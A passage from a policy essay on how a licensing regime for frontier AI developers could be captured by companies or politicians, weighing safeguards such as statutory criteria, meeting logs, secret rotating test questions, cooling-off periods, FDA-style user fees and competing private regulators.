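So far, there is better evidence that companies weaken AI rules than that they use them to shut out competitors. A licensing law could reverse this pattern, because officials could use a fitness test to keep a new company out entirely, and incumbents would then have much more to gain from influencing how officials used the test.

### When politicians do the steering

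Groups outside the AI industry might also bend the criteria. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that advanced AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. Any of them could lobby a central regulator. A lawyers' association might argue, for instance, that a company whose model drafts wills for almost nothing is reckless and unfit for a licence.

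Politicians are a greater danger because they appoint the people who run the authority. Richard Nixon's tapes record him saying in September 1972 that The Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" over the Watergate story, because its owner had to renew its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of Nixon's supporters challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but it paid a lot in legal fees and its share price fell sharply. Licences that expire every few years make it easier to remove a bad developer, but a president could also use each renewal to intimidate responsible developers.

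The administration's actions in 2026 have already raised this concern. LawAI criticised the government for scrambling to restrain a frontier developer with improvised and possibly unlawful powers and no due process, and called this a serious problem even if the decision was justified. The administration was also in a public fight with Anthropic for much of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. Nothing public shows that the gift affected any decision about OpenAI or Anthropic. But if officials could refuse a licence because of a company's character, Anthropic would have reason to wonder whether a similar donation would have improved their view of it.

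Carpenter and Moss's test would miss some of this because it requires an industry to have caused the shift. A president who punishes a critic may be acting for himself, without any company asking him to. The effect on a fitness test would be much the same, because developers would learn that pleasing the president mattered more than finishing their safety tests. A vague fitness test would also make the abuse hard to prove, since officials who disliked a chief executive could write that they doubted his integrity.

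## Rules meant to keep the criteria independent

Companies and politicians can distort a fitness test when it is drafted, when officials apply it, and whenever the authority needs money. No single safeguard prevents all three. Most of the evidence on whether safeguards work comes from other industries, and some of it is discouraging.

### Who writes the criteria

A company that wants to weaken the criteria needs another act of Congress if they are written into the licensing statute, but only has to persuade a few officials if the licensing authority sets them. The July FRONTIER Act defines frontier models and catastrophic risk in its text but gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to the Office of Representative Trahan. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The Under Secretary could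 raise the thresholds that determine which developers the bill covers but not lower them, and so could exempt a company but not add one.

Writing criteria into a statute makes them hard to corrupt, but it also makes mistakes hard to fix. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect traces too small to matter, but a federal court ruled in 1992 that regulators couldn't make exceptions for pesticide residues with trivial risks. Congress didn't change the rule for pesticides until 1996. AI criteria would go out of date much faster. The computing threshold that did not cover o1 was out of date within months.

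Congress could write into law the rules that should rarely change, such as what evidence officials may consider and who has the burden of proof, and let the licensing authority set the tests. Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, with input from industry, academics and civil society.

### Consultation and published tests

American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. This makes it harder for officials to adopt a company's wording unnoticed, but companies write many of the comments. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, cites research showing that industry groups sent 60 to 65 percent of the comments on American accounting standards.

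Comments also tend to come late. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had, on average, about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did before the agency published a draft. An AI authority could publish a log of every meeting about its criteria, starting before the first draft. A log wouldn't stop the meetings, but a rival or a journalist could compare what a company asked for with what it got.

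Publishing test methods also helps keep the criteria independent. Outsiders can examine a benchmark the authority borrows from a developer for bias, and a company that fails can check whether officials applied the test correctly. China has published unusually specific tests for chatbots. Under a standard that Hadfield and Clark describe, a developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second. Officials would have trouble failing a company they disliked if it met those thresholds.

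Companies can cheat on a test they know in advance. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI authority could publish its methods and pass marks but keep the questions secret and replace them often.

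### Officials who may want another job

A cooling-off period bars officials, for some time after they leave office, from working for companies they regulated. It is meant to stop them from favoring future employers, and there is decent evidence that this happens. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies had mostly been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed their skill.

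There is less evidence on the remedy. Law and Long (2011) compared utility commissioners in states with and without such restrictions. Where restrictions applied, fewer commissioners went on to private employers, but commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms. This would be a serious problem for an AI authority, because engineers have few other places to do frontier work and their knowledge could be out of date after two years away.

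The authority could pay departing evaluators during a waiting period. If six left each year and each received $1 million a year for two years, the cost would settle at $12 million a year. Higher pay on the job might also help, but probably not by itself. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that during a corruption crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals, better-paid purchasing officers obtained lower prices only once the city was monitoring prices with moderate intensity. Neither a waiting period nor higher pay changes the outlook of an official who already thinks about safety the way her old employer did.

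### What drug fees did for speed and independence

An authority that depends on Congress for money can lose its budget after an unpopular decision. The usual alternative is to charge the industry fees, as the US Food and Drug Administration has done with drug makers for more than thirty years.

Taxpayers alone paid for drug reviews until 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the FDA charge companies. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an overview for emergency physicians, reports that the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law. Review now takes 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one, according to RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming not gutting PDUFA*. The fees paid for many more reviewers, but AIDS activists were also pressing the FDA to move faster in those years, so the fees may not account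 for all of the improvement.

The law also gave the FDA deadlines, which may have done harm. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes a study led by Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who also wrote about capture. Of 97 drugs that the FDA approved within two months of a deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 other drugs. Carpenter cautioned that nobody could show that two more months would have changed any particular decision. FDA staff disputed his data, but he and his colleagues found a similar pattern in a fuller study in 2012. If Congress gives AI evaluators a deadline, it should therefore let them extend it.

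The effect on independence is harder to judge. Fees paid for 77 percent of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on drug review in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress*. A company can't buy an approval with its fee. The FDA pools the money, and the law sets the total by formula, so the agency gains little by approving one more drug.

Companies' influence comes mainly from negotiations over renewing the law, which expires every five years. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), by the Harvard law student Danny Finley, argues that these talks let companies help set the rules for approving their own products. In the 2012 round, manufacturers negotiated for the FDA to consider evidence beyond the usual controlled trials.

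Finley also cites the FDA's approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug initially priced at $56,000 a year, after its expert committee had recommended rejection for lack of evidence that it worked. Finley's other example is Elevidys, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, for which a senior official overrode reviewers who had found no satisfactory data for some groups of patients. The FDA restricted its use in 2025 after two teenagers who had taken it died of liver failure. These cases are worrying but are weak evidence about fees, because patients and their families campaigned for both drugs and would presumably have done so even if taxpayers had paid for the reviews.

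The fees also didn't protect the FDA from politicians. The administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in 2025, and the agency stops collecting fees during a government shutdown. Congress must also approve the fee amounts every year.

Fees would create another problem for an AI authority because so few companies would pay them. The FDA charged annual fees on nearly 2,800 drug products in 2025. If five AI developers paid equal shares, an authority that revoked one licence would lose a fifth of its fee income. The authority would need a reserve or a guaranteed minimum of public money. The FDA has both, and its reserve covers about 11 and a half weeks of spending.

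### Advocates, outside reviewers and expiry dates

Public-interest groups can oppose companies' demands if they have a seat in the talks and enough money to prepare. In the current round of drug-fee negotiations, they have complained that they don't have a seat. Eglovitch (2025), in *Industry and consumer groups call for improved review practices*, reported that patient groups felt shut out.

Many American states pay an official to represent households when power companies ask for higher prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with such an advocate tended to allow power companies lower returns. That is encouraging, but households agree on wanting lower bills, while AI safety advocates disagree about which dangers matter most. It can also be hard to tell who is independent. A 2017 survey by McCoy and colleagues found that at least 83 percent of the largest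 American patient groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. An AI authority could pay advocates from its pooled fees and require them to disclose their other funding.

Outside review is meant to catch influence that the other safeguards miss. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would report yearly to two congressional committees on verification organisations and recommend ways to protect the organisations' independence. But the office couldn't make anyone act on its recommendations. Hadfield and Clark recount that, before the 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate. Congress could require the authority to answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days, which would at least make the reports harder to ignore.

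An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider rules that have become outdated or captured, but it also gives companies a date to prepare for. All four of the FDA's main fee programmes expire by the end of fiscal year 2027, which could give the current budget cycle unusual influence over the agency's funding and powers, according to National Law Review. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in February 2026 industry negotiators questioned why the FDA had spent more fee money on salaries in a year when it cut staff. The question may have been fair, but companies can raise it while they are negotiating over whether the reviewers will be funded.

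The FDA's trouble comes from letting its funding expire. Congress could make an AI authority's funding permanent and let only the criteria expire. The old criteria could stay in force until Congress replaced them, so that companies couldn't profit by delaying a vote, but this would reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

### Narrow and wide discretion

These safeguards leave open how much officials may decide for themselves. If officials can act only on facts that the law lists, they will find it hard to favour a friend or punish a critic, but even a careful list can't cover every way managers might neglect safety. Wider discretion lets officials act on a pattern of worrying behaviour that breaks no particular rule, but they can also invent such a pattern if they dislike the company.

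Anthropic's June framework offers lawmakers several ways to limit an agency's discretion. Under one option, "cabined discretion", the agency could act only if a required report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough independence, time or access, or if the developer or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency couldn't act on its own assessment of risk. Under another option, it would have to ask a court for any penalty, though temporary orders would be available for imminent dangers.

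A third option, "consistent treatment", would rule out a priorities test. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and couldn't treat a developer better or worse for reasons unrelated to a model's test record or dangerous abilities. This would protect a company whose chief executive had offended the president, but also one whose managers had overruled the safety team three times without an accident.

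Five Democratic senators wrote that Commerce cited an undisclosed security concern for the June controls on Anthropic's models, and that the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). If its discretion had been tightly limited, Commerce couldn't have relied on its own view of the danger, whether that view was right or wrong.

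The senators wanted the government to still be able to act quickly, but to explain its actions. They asked for public standards, the names of the responsible agencies and officials, and a process in which a company gets notice, can submit technical evidence and can appeal. They also asked how the government would treat developers with comparable models consistently, and how it records its informal requests for changes to a model. Informal requests are the easiest kind of pressure to hide, because a company that agrees to one has nothing to appeal.

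The Center for American Progress suggests disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to override a restriction, whichever legal power the executive uses to impose it. One of its concerns is that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. Disclosure would make this much riskier for him. Courts would help less if a case took a year, since a model released a year late may be worth very little.

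Disclosure and appeals make wide discretion safer, but they don't give a judge a definition of "puts safety before profit". A better compromise would give officials less discretion when the consequences are larger. They could have wide discretion to open an inspection or demand an explanation, but much narrower power to fine a company or block a model. To refuse or revoke a licence, the authority would have to identify listed conduct, give written reasons and compare the case with how it had treated others. The drawback is that a developer whose managers plainly don't care about safety would keep its licence until it broke a listed rule.

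### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would reduce the power of any one regulator by creating several, an idea they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would choose an outcome, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make a biological weapon. It would license private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome, and every developer would have to hire one. Developers could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency and have a reason to invest in better testing. The government would check the results and could withdraw a regulator's licence.

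Developers might hire the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. Hadfield and Clark use the rating agencies as a warning, because the government did not formally oversee them. They argue that the government must test regulators' results and be willing to withdraw licences. They also expect regulators to expose competitors that cheat.

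*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model to show that paying regulators well isn't enough to make them test properly. In the model, developers can see how good their regulator is before deciding whether to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good testing costs a regulator $1 million per developer, and the government pays $3 million whenever a regulator catches unsafe work. Developers with a good regulator behave safely, so it catches nothing and loses $1 million per developer. A lazy regulator also catches nothing but has no costs, so regulators choose to be lazy.

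Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something. A good regulator earns $2 million. A lazy one earns $3 million unless the government discovers its failure, so the good one earns more only if the government discovers more than a third of such failures. The government therefore still needs its own skilled evaluators.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, proposes a different way to discourage leniency in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose whether to join his scheme. Those that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a negligent body's licence,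 all its clients would lose that protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

This might work with fifty developers and ten private bodies, but if there were only five developers, three of them might choose the same lenient body. Officials would then hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so sharing a body could protect developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators, though they hope that a global market would be larger.

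Ball would limit the government commission to licensing and investigating the private bodies, with no broad power to make rules, so politicians would have little direct control over developers. The private bodies could set almost any standards they liked, and one could examine a developer's pay scheme or its treatment of safety staff to test whether it puts safety before profit. But a developer that disliked this test could move to a body that didn't use it, so competition between the bodies would probably eliminate such tests faster than lobbying could.

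### One criterion under all the safeguards

A minimum share of spending on safety, like the one California's SB 27 would allow, is a useful test case because it looks objective. The developer in the earlier example used 60 units of computing power to serve customers, 36 to improve its models and 4 for safety research. Under a 10 percent minimum, it would just pass if the law counted only research (4 of 40 units) but fall far short if the law counted everything (4 of 100). A company that serves many customers would lobby for the research-only version, so Congress should specify in the statute which uses count.

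The drug-fee law lists which activities count as drug review, and FDA staff record their time so that fees pay only for those activities. Developers' staff could record their time on safety work in the same way. The law's minimum for public spending is a poor model, because it is the amount the FDA spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation. By 2025 this was $288 million, only 16 percent of total spending on drug review. A minimum for AI safety spending should therefore be a percentage, so that it grows with the company.

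| Safeguard | How it would apply to the minimum | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in statute | Congress sets the percentage and what it is a percentage of | The figure may start as a compromise and soon be out of date |
| Public consultation | The authority publishes a draft list of what counts as safety work, with a log of meetings about it | Companies send most of the comments |
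| Published methods | Every developer sees the same worked examples | Staff rename projects to fit them |
| Cooling-off period | Officials who rule on disputed projects can't join a developer for two years | They may already share a developer's view of what safety work is |
| Pooled fees | A common fund pays the auditors, whom the authority assigns at random | The fund shrinks if a developer loses its licence |
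| Paid advocates | A group can object when the list includes ordinary product work | It may not understand the work well enough |
| Outside review | The Government Accountability Office compares rulings across developers | Congress may not read the report |
| Expiry date | Congress must reconsider the percentage after five years | Developers bargain for a lower one |

Competing private regulators would be poor judges of how much a developer devotes to safety. A regulator that let the developer relabel some of its model training as safety work would put the share at 30 percent instead of 10, and the developer would have a strong incentive to hire that regulator.

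Officials would also need some discretion near the minimum. One developer might spend 9.8 percent on research that the whole industry uses, while another spends 10.1 percent, much of it on repeating tests that its models always pass. With no discretion, the authority would have to punish the first and approve the second. With wide discretion, it could excuse the first, but it could also excuse a president's donor who spent 7 percent. Congress could make a shortfall grounds for inspecting a developer rather than for refusing it a licence. The first developer would then lose some staff time to an inspection it didn't deserve, and the donor would have to show inspectors where the money went.
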